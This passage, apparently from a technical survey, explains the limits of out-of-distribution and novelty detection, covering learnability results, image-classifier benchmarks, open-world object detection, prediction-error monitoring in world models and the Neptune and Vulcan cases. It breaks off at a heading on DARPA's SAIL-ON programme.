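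If the guarantee is false, the rule may miss unfamiliar inputs. An unfamiliar cart moving at 1.7 would be only 0.3 from a familiar speed, so the rule with the 0.5 gap would accept it. The designer could not have learned that the gap was too large from familiar samples alone, no matter how many there were.

### How many samples are enough

Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish two kinds of learnability. Under uniform learnability, a designer can calculate a number of samples in advance that is enough for every possible domain. Under non-uniform learnability, the learner keeps sampling until the data justify stopping. It always stops eventually, but nobody can put a limit on the number beforehand. Their main results are as follows:

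| What the learner knows in advance | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| The supports don't overlap | No | No |
| The supports are more than a known distance apart | Yes | Yes, if familiar inputs lie in a region of known maximum width |
| No overlap, and one of the two densities has a known degree of smoothness | Yes | Yes, under the same limit on width |
| No overlap, and the familiar support is convex | Only on a line | Only on a line |
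| No overlap, a convex familiar support and a familiar distribution with a density | Yes | Only on a line, even with a limit on width |

Hölder continuity limits how fast a density *f* can change by requiring |f(*x*) − f(*y*)| ≤ C|*x* − *y*|^γ, where the constants C and γ are known. If the familiar density is smooth in this sense, it must fall towards zero near any unfamiliar input, so the learner can accept regions where samples are common. If the unfamiliar density is smooth instead, little of it can lie close to a familiar input, so the learner can fairly safely accept small regions around the samples.

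A convex set contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, so the learner can accept everything that lies between its samples. This can still fail on a plane if nearly all familiar inputs lie exactly on a circle. The shape formed by joining the samples then touches the circle only at the samples, so the learner flags almost every new familiar input as unfamiliar. Requiring the distribution of inputs to have a density rules this out, because it prevents probability from concentrating on a boundary.

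The limit on width matters because of Garov and Chaudhuri's no-free-lunch theorem. Under this theorem, detection isn't uniformly learnable if the possible domains can divide arbitrarily large sets of points into familiar and unfamiliar in every way, and can also shift probability freely among the points on each side.

To see why, suppose a designer plans for 100 samples, and that 200 of 300 points, chosen at random, are familiar and the other 100 are unfamiliar. The learner sees at most 100 of the familiar points in its samples. At least 200 points remain, at least half of them familiar, and the learner can't tell which. If it saw 100 different points and flags all the rest, it raises a false alarm on half of the familiar inputs. If it accepts all the rest, it misses every unfamiliar input. The general lower bound on risk is the smaller of α and (1 − α)/2, and the same argument works for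 more samples with a larger set of points.

This theorem still applies when the gap is known, because the points can be spread along an endless line with more than the gap between neighbours. It no longer applies if the region's width is also limited, because only so many well-separated points then fit. Garov and Chaudhuri's proof divides the region into M small cubes, with M less than (2√*d* × W/τ)^*d* for *d* dimensions, width W and gap τ, and shows that (M/ε) ln(M/ε) samples are enough. For speeds within a range of 10 and a gap of 0.5, M is at most 40, and about 5,350 samples bring the risk below 5% with at least 95% probability. With ten measurements instead of one, the limit on M rises to about 10²¹. Far fewer samples may be needed if the data occupy a small part of the space, but the proof doesn't guarantee this.

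Fang and colleagues give two further conditions under which detection is learnable. The first applies when only finitely many familiar distributions are possible and the inputs are bounded. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each familiar distribution, a single rule comes close to the best result on both kinds of error against every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany it. Detection is also learnable if a simple class of rules always contains a perfect one and the combined density of familiar and unfamiliar inputs stays between known limits, which prevents unfamiliar inputs from being concentrated in a tiny region. The researchers conclude that no single algorithm should be expected to work everywhere.

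### What a designer has to supply

In each positive result, the designer supplies information about how unfamiliar inputs differ from familiar ones, such as a minimum distance between the two or a limit on how tightly the unfamiliar inputs can cluster. Additional data on familiar inputs can't replace that information. For example, an overseer can estimate how robots' speeds vary, but it can't learn from those speeds how fast a drone flies.

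However many samples the learner has, none of the guarantees of reliable detection covers a missing entity that produces familiar inputs, such as R11 in a picture or the battery robot on the power meter.

If the detector receives a count of the robots in view instead of separate pictures, the guarantees can cover R11. When the familiar count is ten, a count of eleven differs from it by one, so the procedure with a gap of 0.5 flags it. This choice of input relies on the designer knowing that an intruder would change the count. The detector won't flag R11 if it enters while R4 is out of view, because the count is still ten.

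Learned features can omit a difference that was present in the input. In *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) study detectors whose features are learned from a substitute task instead of class labels. Suppose a network learns to match two crops of the same picture and can do so from the lighting and background alone. If it keeps only what the task needs, its features carry no information about a robot's cargo, so no detector built on them can recognise a forbidden load. Yang and colleagues call this label blindness and prove that selecting the training pictures by cargo doesn't prevent it, provided cargo is independent of what the task uses.

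The theorem assumes a maximally compressed representation, so it might not apply to a real network that keeps extra detail. But any compression discards some information, so the features will always be unable to support some distinction. Yang and colleagues also prove that nobody can guarantee a real system will never meet unfamiliar inputs that overlap with familiar ones.

### Examples of the unfamiliar

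Showing the learner unfamiliar examples is another way to supply the missing information. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) analyses how much this helps in a related problem, where a detector must decide whether a language model ever produces a false statement.

Suppose the true statements are either all the positive whole numbers or only those from 1 to some limit, and the model outputs every positive whole number. A detector given the true examples 1 to 50 can't determine whether 51 is false or just hasn't appeared yet. If it reports an error, 51 may then appear as a true example. The same can happen with 52 and every later number, so the detector may keep changing its answer forever. If it never reports an error, it will be wrong whenever the limit is 50. Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection from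 true examples alone is possible only for collections of candidate truths that meet a restrictive condition, and most collections don't meet it.

Detection becomes possible for every countable collection if the detector also receives labelled false examples. In the proof, the detector receives a stream that eventually labels every possible statement. It checks whether the model produces any statement labelled false, and reports an error when it finds one. The detector is looking items up in a growing list, and the theorem puts no limit on how long this takes. An overseer that learned this way would find a missing entity only after somebody had labelled an example of it.

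Unlabelled data from deployment are easier to get. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) describes a setting in which the learner also receives a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, with no indication of which is which. A cluster that appears in the mixture but not in the training data may be something new, or it may be familiar things that have changed.

Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, calculates what that ambiguity costs. Take 1,000 inputs, of which 50 are unfamiliar but look exactly like the strangest tenth of familiar ones. The other 950 include 95 from that tenth, so 145 inputs look alike. In a second world all 1,000 inputs are familiar, and harmless drift has made the strange-looking ones more common. The unlabelled data are the same in both worlds. If the detector must keep its false alarm rate to 10% in the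 second world, it can flag at most 100 of the 145, so it catches at most 69% of the unfamiliar inputs in the first. With a permitted false alarm rate *f*, the general limit is

κ = *f* / (α + *f*(1 − α))

At α = 0.5 it falls to 18%. The limit applies to this unfavourable case, but unfamiliar inputs that look less like familiar ones are easier to detect.

Learning during deployment can also make a detector worse. Some detectors store the strangest inputs they receive as examples of the unfamiliar. If a batch contains only familiar inputs, they store slightly unusual familiar ones by mistake. These wrong entries make similar inputs look strange, which leads to more wrong entries. Balachandran models the chance that the next entry is wrong as *a* + *b*ρ, where ρ is the share of entries already wrong. If *b* is below 1, that share settles at *a*/(1 − *b*), which is 40% for *a* = 0.02 and *b*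 = 0.95. If *b* is 1 or more, the whole memory ends up wrong.

Balachandran's remedy is to test each candidate against a reserve of familiar data that the detector never updates. This breaks the loop, but the reserve goes out of date. In Balachandran's measurements, detectors set to a 10% false alarm rate on their training data raised false alarms on 19.4% of familiar inputs at test time.

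## Experiments on image classifiers that meet unknown classes

Many overseers recognise objects with an image classifier, a program trained on labelled pictures. To test how a classifier responds to unknown classes, researchers train it on some classes and then show it pictures of others.

### Why a classifier always picks a known label

An ordinary classifier has one output for each class in its training data. For a picture *x*, it computes a number called a logit for each class, and the softmax function turns the logits ℓ₁ to ℓ_K into probabilities:

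p(*c* | *x*) = e^(ℓ_c) / (e^(ℓ₁) + … + e^(ℓ_K))

The probabilities that a classifier assigns to its known classes always add up to 1, so those classes share all of the probability whatever the picture shows. This is domain closure applied to kinds. *SmoothOperator* (Bahavan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a diagnostic tool that has learned five skin conditions and assigns a sixth to one of the five.

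Suppose a warehouse camera's image classifier is trained to recognize robots, forklifts and boxes, and a picture of a drone produces logits of 6, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 403.4, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 407.1, so the classifier labels the drone a robot with a probability of 403.4/407.1, or 99.1%. This probability is conditional on the picture showing one of the three classes, because the classifier has no output for "none of these".

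In 2013 Walter Scheirer and colleagues used the term "open-space risk" for the risk of assigning a known class to inputs far from any training example of that class. They proposed that a recogniser should reduce both this risk and its ordinary errors. OpenMax, which Abhijit Bendale and Terrance Boult published in 2016, added an "unknown" output to the classifier. It measures how far a picture's logits are from the average logits for each likely class, and moves probability to "unknown" if that distance is extreme compared with the distances for training pictures.

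### Three scores for strangeness

Most current detectors leave the trained classifier unchanged. They calculate a score from its internal values and flag any picture that scores below a threshold.

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, max p(*c* | *x*). The drone above scores 0.991, so this detector accepts it as a robot.

The energy score is the logarithm of the softmax denominator:

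E(*x*) = log(e^(ℓ₁) + … + e^(ℓ_K))

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, whereas energy also depends on how large the logits are. Suppose a typical robot produces logits of 12, 7 and 6. Its softmax probabilities are the same as the drone's, but its energy is 12.0 and the drone's is 6.0, so a threshold of 9 would separate them. A drone that produced logits as large as a robot's would pass both tests.

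The Mahalanobis score uses features, the list of numbers *z* that the network computes just before the logits. Engineers record the average features μ_c of each class and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how features normally vary around those averages. The score is the negative squared distance to the nearest class, measured in units of that normal variation:

M(*x*) = −min over *c* of (*z* − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ_c)ᵀ

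For example, suppose one feature has a variance of 4 among robots and another 0.25. A picture that differs from the robot average by 3 on the first feature scores −9/4, or −2.25. A picture that differs by 2 on the second scores −4/0.25, or −16, so it counts as much stranger even though it is closer to the average in ordinary distance.

### Near and far unknowns

Researchers call an unknown class "near" if it resembles the known ones and "far" if it doesn't. Besides AUROC, they usually report FPR@95, the share of unknown pictures a detector accepts as known when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known ones. FPR stands for "false positive rate", but for detecting unknowns the figure is the miss rate at a false alarm rate of 5%.

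*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a strong classifier of the 1,000 classes in the ImageNet image collection. The table gives the best result for each set of unknowns.

| Unknown pictures | Type | AUROC | Missed at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | far | 0.998 | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O, varied objects | far | 0.988 | 5.8% |
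| Textures | far | 0.941 | 21.2% |
| NINCO, hand-checked objects | near | 0.967 | 16.9% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard set | near | 0.927 | 33.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | near | 0.842 | 65.0% |

These figures overstate how well a detector would do in practice, because someone installing one couldn't choose the best one for unknowns they hadn't met. Flaws in some older test sets lower the scores instead. Textures and the Semantic Shift Benchmark, for example, contain stray pictures of known classes, and a detector that correctly accepts those pictures is marked wrong.

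A 5% false alarm rate is also high for a camera that runs all day. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 pictures show something unknown. The detector raises 495 false alarms on the other 9,900. If the unknowns are like those in NINCO, it catches 83 of them, so about one alarm in seven is real. If they are like those in Fi-ImageNet-1k, it catches 35, and about one alarm in fifteen is real.

Raising the threshold for an alarm makes a detector miss many more unknowns. In *ICONIC-444* (2026), a benchmark of 3.1 million images, OpenMax missed 32% of unknowns on average at a false alarm rate of 5%, and 71% at a rate of 1%. Its average AUROC of 0.913 does not reflect this increase.

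The same detector can miss far more unknown images when they resemble the known classes. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) presents a detector built on a model that compares images with words. With ImageNet as the known classes, it missed 18% of textures but 61% of the objects in NINCO. With CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, it missed 0.01% of handwritten digits but 60% of photographs from CIFAR-10, a similar collection. A nearly perfect score on digits is therefore weak evidence of how well the same detector would handle a new kind of vehicle.

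### The Semantic Shift Benchmark

Images of unknown classes often differ from images of known ones in lighting, style or resolution, and a detector can use those differences without recognising a new kind of thing. Sagar Vaze and colleagues built the Semantic Shift Benchmark in 2022 to prevent this. Its unknown classes share many visual attributes with the known ones, so the detector has to rely on finer distinctions.

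EVA02-L missed 30.0% of the benchmark's easy ImageNet set and 33.1% of its hard set. *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) tested its own score on a different network and reported an AUROC of 0.831 on the hard set and 0.986 on the iNaturalist plants.

Vaze and colleagues also found that ordinary classifiers could match specialised open-set methods if engineers trained them well enough on the known classes. However, *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) reports that while a basic level of accuracy generally helps detection, gaining more through sophisticated training can harm it. The particular pairing of network and detector accounted for over 20% of the variation in its results.

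One detector in the CORE comparison, ASH, sets a network's weaker activations to zero before recomputing the logits. Its average AUROC was 0.808 on one network and 0.368 on another, which is worse than guessing. ASH relies on most activations being near zero, which isn't true of the second network's design. An engineer who replaced an overseer's classifier with a more accurate one could therefore ruin its detector, and would have to test the new pair to find out.

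### When the missing thing is a word

Rozumnyi and colleagues built Fi-ImageNet-1k from ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures. Other researchers had rechecked these and found 2,597 that they could not confidently assign to any of the 1,000 classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues kept the 655 of those that showed an identifiable object from outside the classes. One showed a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, but was labeled "electric ray". People had already mistaken these objects for known classes, which helps explain why detectors make the same mistake.

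The team also tested models that match pictures to words. Such a model can compare a picture with the known class names and with a second list of names for things outside the known classes. The score is the share of the total similarity that falls on known names:

s(*x*) = K / (K + N)

Here K is the picture's total similarity to the known names and N is its total similarity to the outside names. Suppose a picture of a drone has K = 10. If the outside list contains only furniture and fruit, N might be 1, and the score is 0.91. If adding "drone" to the list raises N to 91, the score falls to 0.10 and the detector flags the picture.

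Without a list of outside names, the best of these models missed 72% of the Fi-ImageNet pictures. Rozumnyi and colleagues then asked a language model to name about 20 close relatives of each known class, which gave some 19,600 outside names and cut the misses to 51%. When they supplied the correct names of the unknown objects, the misses fell to 6%.

So the model could already tell most of these objects apart from the known classes, but its list lacked the right entries. Generating names automatically is an improvement because nobody has to foresee each object. However, the 6% figure describes performance after somebody has corrected the list, when the objects are no longer missing from it.

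### Errors in the tests themselves

Some engineers tune a detector on examples of unknown pictures and normally check it on different pictures from the same collection. *Dataset identity, not novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) compared that check with a stricter one, which used a collection that was not used in tuning.

| Detector | ImageNet, usual check | ImageNet, new collection | CIFAR-100, usual check | CIFAR-100, new collection |
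|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning on unknowns | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| Linear rule fitted to all features | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

Most of the apparent gain came from learning to recognise a particular collection of images. On CIFAR-100, the fitted rule did worse on a new collection than an untuned score did. The common practice of choosing a single constant on a separate validation collection did not inflate the results.

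A flawed test can also make a detector look worse than it is. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a document classifier that had an AUROC of 0.326 at detecting memos. Memos were supposed to be the unknown class, but they were in the training data, so the detector correctly treated them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the classifier, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

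### Unknown objects within a scene

In benchmarks, a classifier normally makes one judgement per picture. A camera above a warehouse floor captures many objects at once, so the overseer also has to find them. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, point out that a system may misclassify or ignore an object it never saw in training. Their example is a kangaroo, which is absent from typical driving data.

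In open-world object detection, a program draws boxes around objects, labels the known ones with their class and labels the rest "unknown". Researchers usually test it on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labels for 80 classes. They teach the program some classes and withhold the labels of the others. The main measure is unknown recall, the share of objects from the unlabeled classes that the program both boxes and labels "unknown". A box counts if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together.

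Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *NEST*, traced what happened to the withheld objects in an existing detector. The detector had boxed 61% of them and labelled them unknown, but then discarded them. It keeps only its 100 highest-scoring boxes per picture, and patches of background scored higher than the unknown objects. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate component to predict how well a box fits an object of any kind, and used its predictions to choose the 100 boxes.

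The new detector found between 29.8% and 43.5% of unknown objects, depending on the test, so it missed more than half even at its best. The strongest earlier detectors found between 13.2% and 31.9%. Part of the gain came from labelling more boxes "unknown", but with equal numbers of such boxes, the new detector still found 1.2 to 1.6 times as many unknown objects.

*Knowing the Unknown* (2026) notes that a program can raise its recall just by proposing more unknown boxes. The usual remedy is to cap the number of boxes, because false alarms are hard to count. COCO labels only 80 classes, so if a program puts a box around a lamp post, the labels don't show whether it has found a real unknown object or made a mistake.

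NEST also tries to place each unknown object in a broader category. If the program knows dogs and giraffes, it can learn a region of feature space for "animal" that leaves room for a zebra. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is useful because a zebra, unlike a fallen tree, may move by itself. The method needs a ready-made hierarchy of categories with at least two known branches in the relevant category. In the two standard benchmarks, the most specific correct category for at least 90% of unknown objects was "object". The researchers therefore made a third benchmark that introduced the classes in random order, and on it NEST placed unknown objects more accurately than four earlier methods.

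### The charge that detectors measure the wrong thing

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better scores cannot solve the basic problem, because the scores don't measure the probability that a picture comes from outside the known classes. A feature-based score such as Mahalanobis measures whether a picture has unusual features, and a logit-based score measures whether the classifier is unsure which known label to choose. The researchers give examples where these scores are a poor guide to whether a picture comes from outside the known classes.

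In one experiment, a small network trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) classified them with 95% accuracy. It was then tested on dogs. The network had learned features that separate cats from airplanes and trucks, and dogs share most of those features, so its features for dogs and cats overlapped almost entirely. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

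In another test, a network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks with high confidence, about the same as for real trucks. No confidence threshold could have separated the dogs from the trucks.

A classifier can also be uncertain about a picture in which everything is familiar. Many ImageNet pictures show objects from several known classes, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse, so the classifier is rightly unsure which label to give. When Li and colleagues compared such pictures with unknown ones, scores based on uncertainty had an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 networks and three sets of unknowns, the maximum softmax probability missed 66.5% of unknown pictures at a 5% false alarm rate.

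#### The oracle test

To find out whether the features contained enough information to tell known pictures from unknown ones, the researchers trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from labelled features of both groups. A real detector wouldn't have these labelled features for both. If even the oracle confuses the two groups, the researchers attribute the remaining error to indistinguishable features and call it irreducible. That term is a little strong, since a non-linear classifier might separate features that a linear one can't.

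They found a second source of error in features that are irrelevant to the unknown class. When they used the unknown pictures to select the most useful feature directions, the Mahalanobis AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But directions chosen for one set of unknowns made detection worse on others, and there is no way to identify the useful directions in advance from pictures of known classes alone.

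#### Attempted remedies

Li and colleagues tested several common remedies:

- Larger models helped, but slowly. On ImageNet-OOD, a set of near unknowns, the largest network they tried still had over 5% error from indistinguishable features. The best detector also remained well below the oracle.
- Adding an "unseen" class worked only for unknowns like those in training. They taught a network keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unseen class. It then recognised bottles and cans as unseen, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.
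- Training a network to be unsure about a collection of outside pictures improved detection on most tests. It also cut accuracy by more than 10% on known classes whose appearance had changed.

Li and colleagues also examined methods that measure how uncertain a network is about its own parameters, for example by training an ensemble of networks and checking whether they agree. This uncertainty shrinks as the known data grow, even though the unknown classes remain just as unknown. They tested this with an approximation that treats only the last layer as uncertain, and detection got worse as they added data. They did not test an ensemble this way, so their case against ensembles rests on the general argument that more data shrinks this uncertainty.

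Another approach models how probable each picture is and flags improbable ones. Li and colleagues object that the result depends on how finely the model sorts familiar pictures into categories. If half of the training pictures show 1,000 breeds of dog and half show 10 breeds of cat, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A model of breeds would therefore rate every dog as far less probable than any cat, although both are familiar.

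### How far newer methods answer the charge

CORE, the method from Yang, Kim and Bahk, challenges part of this picture, although they didn't write it as a reply. They split a picture's features *z* into a part that points along the predicted class's weights *w* and a remainder:

*z* = *z*∥ + *z*⊥, where *z*∥ = (*z* · *w* / |*w*|²) *w*

The logit for the predicted class depends only on *z*∥. Yang and colleagues found that when a picture belongs to a known class, the remainder *z*⊥ tends to point in a direction characteristic of that class. They call this tendency a membership signal, and it is weaker for pictures of unknown classes. Their method puts this signal and the energy score on a common scale and adds them.

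Averaged over five combinations of network and known classes, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.849, compared with 0.813 for the remainder alone and 0.806 for energy alone. A trained classifier therefore keeps useful information beyond its confidence in a label, and the three-class network's failure to detect dogs is weak evidence about networks with a thousand classes.

But both parts of the score come from the same features, so if a dog and a cat have the same *z* and the same predicted label, they also have the same *z*⊥. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their signal weakens when the unknown class is very close to a known one. Despite the improvement in AUROC, their method missed 59% of pictures of unknown classes on average at a 5% false alarm rate.

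Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measure a picture's novelty by how much it would increase the diversity of the stored training features. This avoids modeling how probable each picture is, but if the training set had cats and no dogs, a dog whose features matched a cat's would add no diversity, so the method would miss it.

Balachandran responds to Li and colleagues by name and largely agrees with them. In 19 tests free of the memo error, a linear classifier trained on labelled unknowns detected them with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00. No detector without those labels performed as well. These tests disturbed a network and recorded how its output changed, so this performance gap isn't limited to the features that Li and colleagues examined.

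The evidence supports a narrower version of the charge. Existing scores detect many far unknowns well, so measuring a substitute for novelty can still be useful. Near unknowns are harder for two reasons, which the oracle tests help to separate. Sometimes the network has discarded the difference between known and unknown classes, as with cats and dogs. More often, in large models, the network retains the difference but the detector has no information that it matters. According to the learnability theorems, a designer has to supply that information, which is why supplying the names of the unknown objects in Fi-ImageNet-1k had such a large effect.

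### What the benchmarks leave out

In most benchmarks the known classes look the same in testing as in training, apart from ordinary variation, but in a warehouse the lighting changes and robots get dirty. *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (Chaudhari, Wald and Saria, 2025) reports that detection gets substantially worse when the known classes change at the same time as a new one appears. It also notes that no method can be guaranteed to do better than chance without some assumption about how the known classes change.

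The tester also chooses the unknown object, and usually has a name for it. COCO's withheld classes come from a list of 80 that people wrote in advance. Fi-ImageNet-1k is less artificial, because its objects got into ImageNet by mistake. But Rozumnyi and colleagues left out 980 of the 2,597 pictures because their annotators couldn't settle on a label. Some of those pictures were blurred or empty, but any object too strange to name would have been left out too.

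An object that the tester counts as unknown may be familiar to the network, because many large models learn from huge picture collections before engineers train them on the known classes. Li and colleagues found that networks were much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD pictures if they had first trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection those pictures came from. These networks had already learned from pictures of the "unknown" classes.

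These tests also ask only about kinds, so a benchmark would count "robot" as the correct label for an eleventh robot.

Finally, the testers always put the unknown object in front of the camera, so the miss rates cover only objects that appear in a picture. Even a detector with an AUROC of 1 would miss a drone in an aisle with no camera, because it would have no picture to score.

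## Experiments on agents that monitor their own prediction errors

A drone in an aisle with no camera may still draw mains power or block a robot's path. An overseer that predicts power use and travel times could then detect the drone from errors in those predictions.

Indirect detection has a condition: the missing entity must change the observations in a way that no setting of the existing model can reproduce. Most models contain adjustable numbers, such as the power each robot draws, which engineers or the overseer itself tune to fit the data. If *y* is the observation and f(θ) is the model's prediction with settings θ, the residual that matters is the smallest one that any allowed setting leaves:

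*r* = min over θ of |*y* − f(θ)|

If *r* is no larger than ordinary noise, the observations give the overseer no sign that anything is missing from its model.

### Refitting the power model

In the warehouse, the meter reads 2 kW more than the model predicts. If the draw per robot is fixed at 2 kW, that excess is four standard deviations, which noise alone would produce about once in 30,000 readings. If the draw is adjustable, raising it to 2.2 kW brings the prediction to 22 kW and eliminates the residual. An overseer that recalibrated itself every night would make this change and attribute the excess to ten slightly inefficient robots.

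Outside knowledge of the settings limits this. Suppose engineers measured a robot's power draw on a test bench and know it to within 0.05 kW, with the same error for every robot. The total for ten robots is then uncertain by 0.5 kW. Combined with the meter's 0.5 kW, this gives a standard deviation of about 0.7 kW. The excess is now 2.8 standard deviations, which is weaker evidence but still worth investigating.

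The overseer can also switch off five of the ten robots. The refitted model then predicts a total of 5 × 2.2 = 11 kW, but if an eleventh robot were still running, the total would be 5 × 2 + 2 = 12 kW. With an average of four readings, these totals are four standard deviations apart. But if the model also has an adjustable constant, so that the total is *a* + *b* × (number of robots running), then *a* = 2 and *b* = 2 fit every reading and the residual disappears again. The only remaining sign of the eleventh robot is the constant, a 2 kW load that belongs to no listed robot, and somebody has to inspect the model's fitted parameters to find it.

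### Neptune and Vulcan

Astronomers have twice inferred an unseen planet from a famous residual, but only one of the planets existed. In the 1820s Alexis Bouvard found that Uranus was straying from the positions his tables predicted, and he suggested that an unknown planet was pulling on it. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where such a planet would have to be. Johann Galle found Neptune within one degree of that position on 23 September 1846, the night Le Verrier's letter reached Berlin. Earlier observers had seen Neptune many times, but astronomers recognised it as a planet only after using the residual to work out where to look.

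Le Verrier then applied the same reasoning to Mercury. The point of its orbit closest to the Sun was advancing faster than Newton's theory predicted, by about 43 arcseconds a century in modern measurements. In 1859 he attributed the difference to an unseen planet or a group of asteroids inside Mercury's orbit. An amateur astronomer reported seeing an object cross the Sun that year, and Le Verrier named the planet Vulcan. Astronomers searched for decades and several claimed to have seen it, but nobody could confirm a sighting. In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity explained Mercury's motion without an extra planet.

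The anomalies in the orbits of Uranus and Mercury were both real, and Le Verrier could account for each with a hypothetical body. The prediction errors showed that the astronomers' model was wrong, but not whether it was missing a planet or used the wrong law of gravity. Astronomers established that Neptune existed only when they saw it through a telescope.

A third possibility was that one of the model's numbers was wrong. Percival Lowell thought a "Planet X" beyond Neptune caused the small remaining discrepancies in the orbit of Uranus. The search for it led to the discovery of Pluto in 1930, but Pluto was far too light to have caused them. Measurements from the Voyager 2 spacecraft later showed that astronomers had overestimated Neptune's mass, and correcting it removed the discrepancies.

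### Slow drift in a simulated robot's sensors

Modern agents often learn a world model, a program that predicts the next observation from the current one and the agent's action. Its prediction errors can serve as a residual. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (March 2026), Hong tested how well this works when the agent's sensors go wrong gradually.

Hong trained agents to control four simulated walking or running bodies, and trained a small neural network to predict each body's next state. Each test lasted 1,000 steps. From step 300, Hong added to the velocity readings an error that grew by ε at every step. Three kinds of detector tested the squared prediction error for a high average, a high variance or extreme individual values, compared with the first 300 steps. Each condition had 80 test runs.

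Every environment had a sharp threshold for detecting drift. Detectors rarely responded to drift below it and nearly always detected drift some way above it, unless the body fell over first. The table gives the thresholds for the detectors that used the average error.

| Simulated body | Normal prediction error | Threshold drift per step |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner | 0.163 | 0.0003 to 0.004 |
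| Hopper, a single leg | 0.002 | 0.007 to 0.012 |
| Walker2d, a two-legged walker | 0.095 | 0.0003 to 0.003 |
| Ant, a four-legged body | 0.025 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |

A more accurate world model didn't lower the threshold. Enlarging HalfCheetah's network cut its normal prediction error from 0.254 to 0.145, but the detectors measured errors relative to their usual spread, which also shrank. Hopper had the most accurate model and the highest threshold.

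In Walker2d, detectors raised false alarms in 12% to 44% of tests with almost no drift. CUSUM, a standard industrial method that adds up small deviations over time, raised false alarms in over 95% of tests without drift.

Delay mattered most for Hopper. With a drift of 0.05 per step, well above its threshold, the body fell over after an average of 25 steps and no detector fired, because the detectors needed about 50 steps of data. Hopper is a poor guide to sturdier machines, since it fell in about half of the tests even with almost no drift, but a detector is of little use on any machine if the damage happens before it has enough data.

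No detector responded to an error that swung back and forth every 100 steps, at any strength tested. Hong attributes this to positive and negative errors cancelling, but that can't be right as it stands, because the detectors used squared errors. Size explains part of the difference from steady drift. At ε = 0.01, the drift reached 7 by the end of the test, while the swinging error never exceeded 0.01. It is less clear why the detectors also missed swings of 0.5. The result is a good reason to test monitors on periodic disturbances, but it doesn't prove that prediction errors can never reveal them.

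These detectors only signaled that something had changed. Hong did not study how an agent could attribute the change to a faulty sensor, and the agents did not repair their models. A missing entity whose influence grew slowly could produce the same prediction errors.

### An alarm without a tuned threshold

Choosing a threshold requires some idea of how large an unfamiliar change will be. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2023) proposes a test that avoids this requirement by comparing the world model's predictions with one another.

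Their agent combines a summary of its history with the current picture to form a compressed description of the situation. The test measures how far this full description is from three others, made from the history alone, from the picture alone and from neither. The distance is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The situation counts as normal if

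D(history alone) ≤ D(neither) − D(picture alone)

The left side is the agent's surprise, or how much the picture changes what the history predicted. The right side is how much the picture helps without any history. Suppose the three distances are normally 1, 10 and 3, in the order they appear in the formula. Since 1 is less than 10 − 3 = 7, there is no alarm. If an unfamiliar object changes them to 9, 10 and 6, the right side falls to 4, which is less than 9, so the alarm goes off.

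Zollicoffer and colleagues changed video games, grid puzzles and simulated robots after training, and ran 300 episodes of each changed version. Their new test had a false alarm rate of at most about 1% in every unchanged environment. An earlier detector, RIQN, had rates of 17% to 43% on the four video games. RIQN was sometimes faster. On one pole-balancing task it detected the change in about 6 steps, compared with 52 for the new test, but its false alarm rate on that family of tasks was as high as 68%.

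The delay depended heavily on how visible the change was:

- When cars in the game *Freeway* became invisible, the alarm came almost at once.
- When a boxer lost the use of one arm, it took 53 steps on average.
- When a four-legged robot's joints became stiffer or looser, it took 90 to 113 steps, and the AUROC was about 0.51, barely better than guessing.

The researchers measured delays from when a change first became observable, so the delays exclude any time an entity spent in the environment before the agent could observe it. For an overseer, that could be most of the time the entity is present.

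An alarm could also have the wrong cause. In one grid puzzle, the researchers disabled the goal and counted an alarm as correct if the agent was interacting with the goal at the time. The agent had always walked through a door from left to right, so the far side of the open door also set off the alarm, although it had been there all along. The agent had correctly detected a gap in its experience, but an operator would have wrongly concluded that the world had changed. Accuracy was 49%, and it rose to 91% after the researchers trained the agent from both sides of the door.

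The method does not identify what caused an alarm or repair the agent. Zollicoffer and colleagues suggest that after an alarm, the agent could halt and wait for an operator to retrain it, or try to update its own policy.

### Novelty in DARPA's SAIL-ON programme

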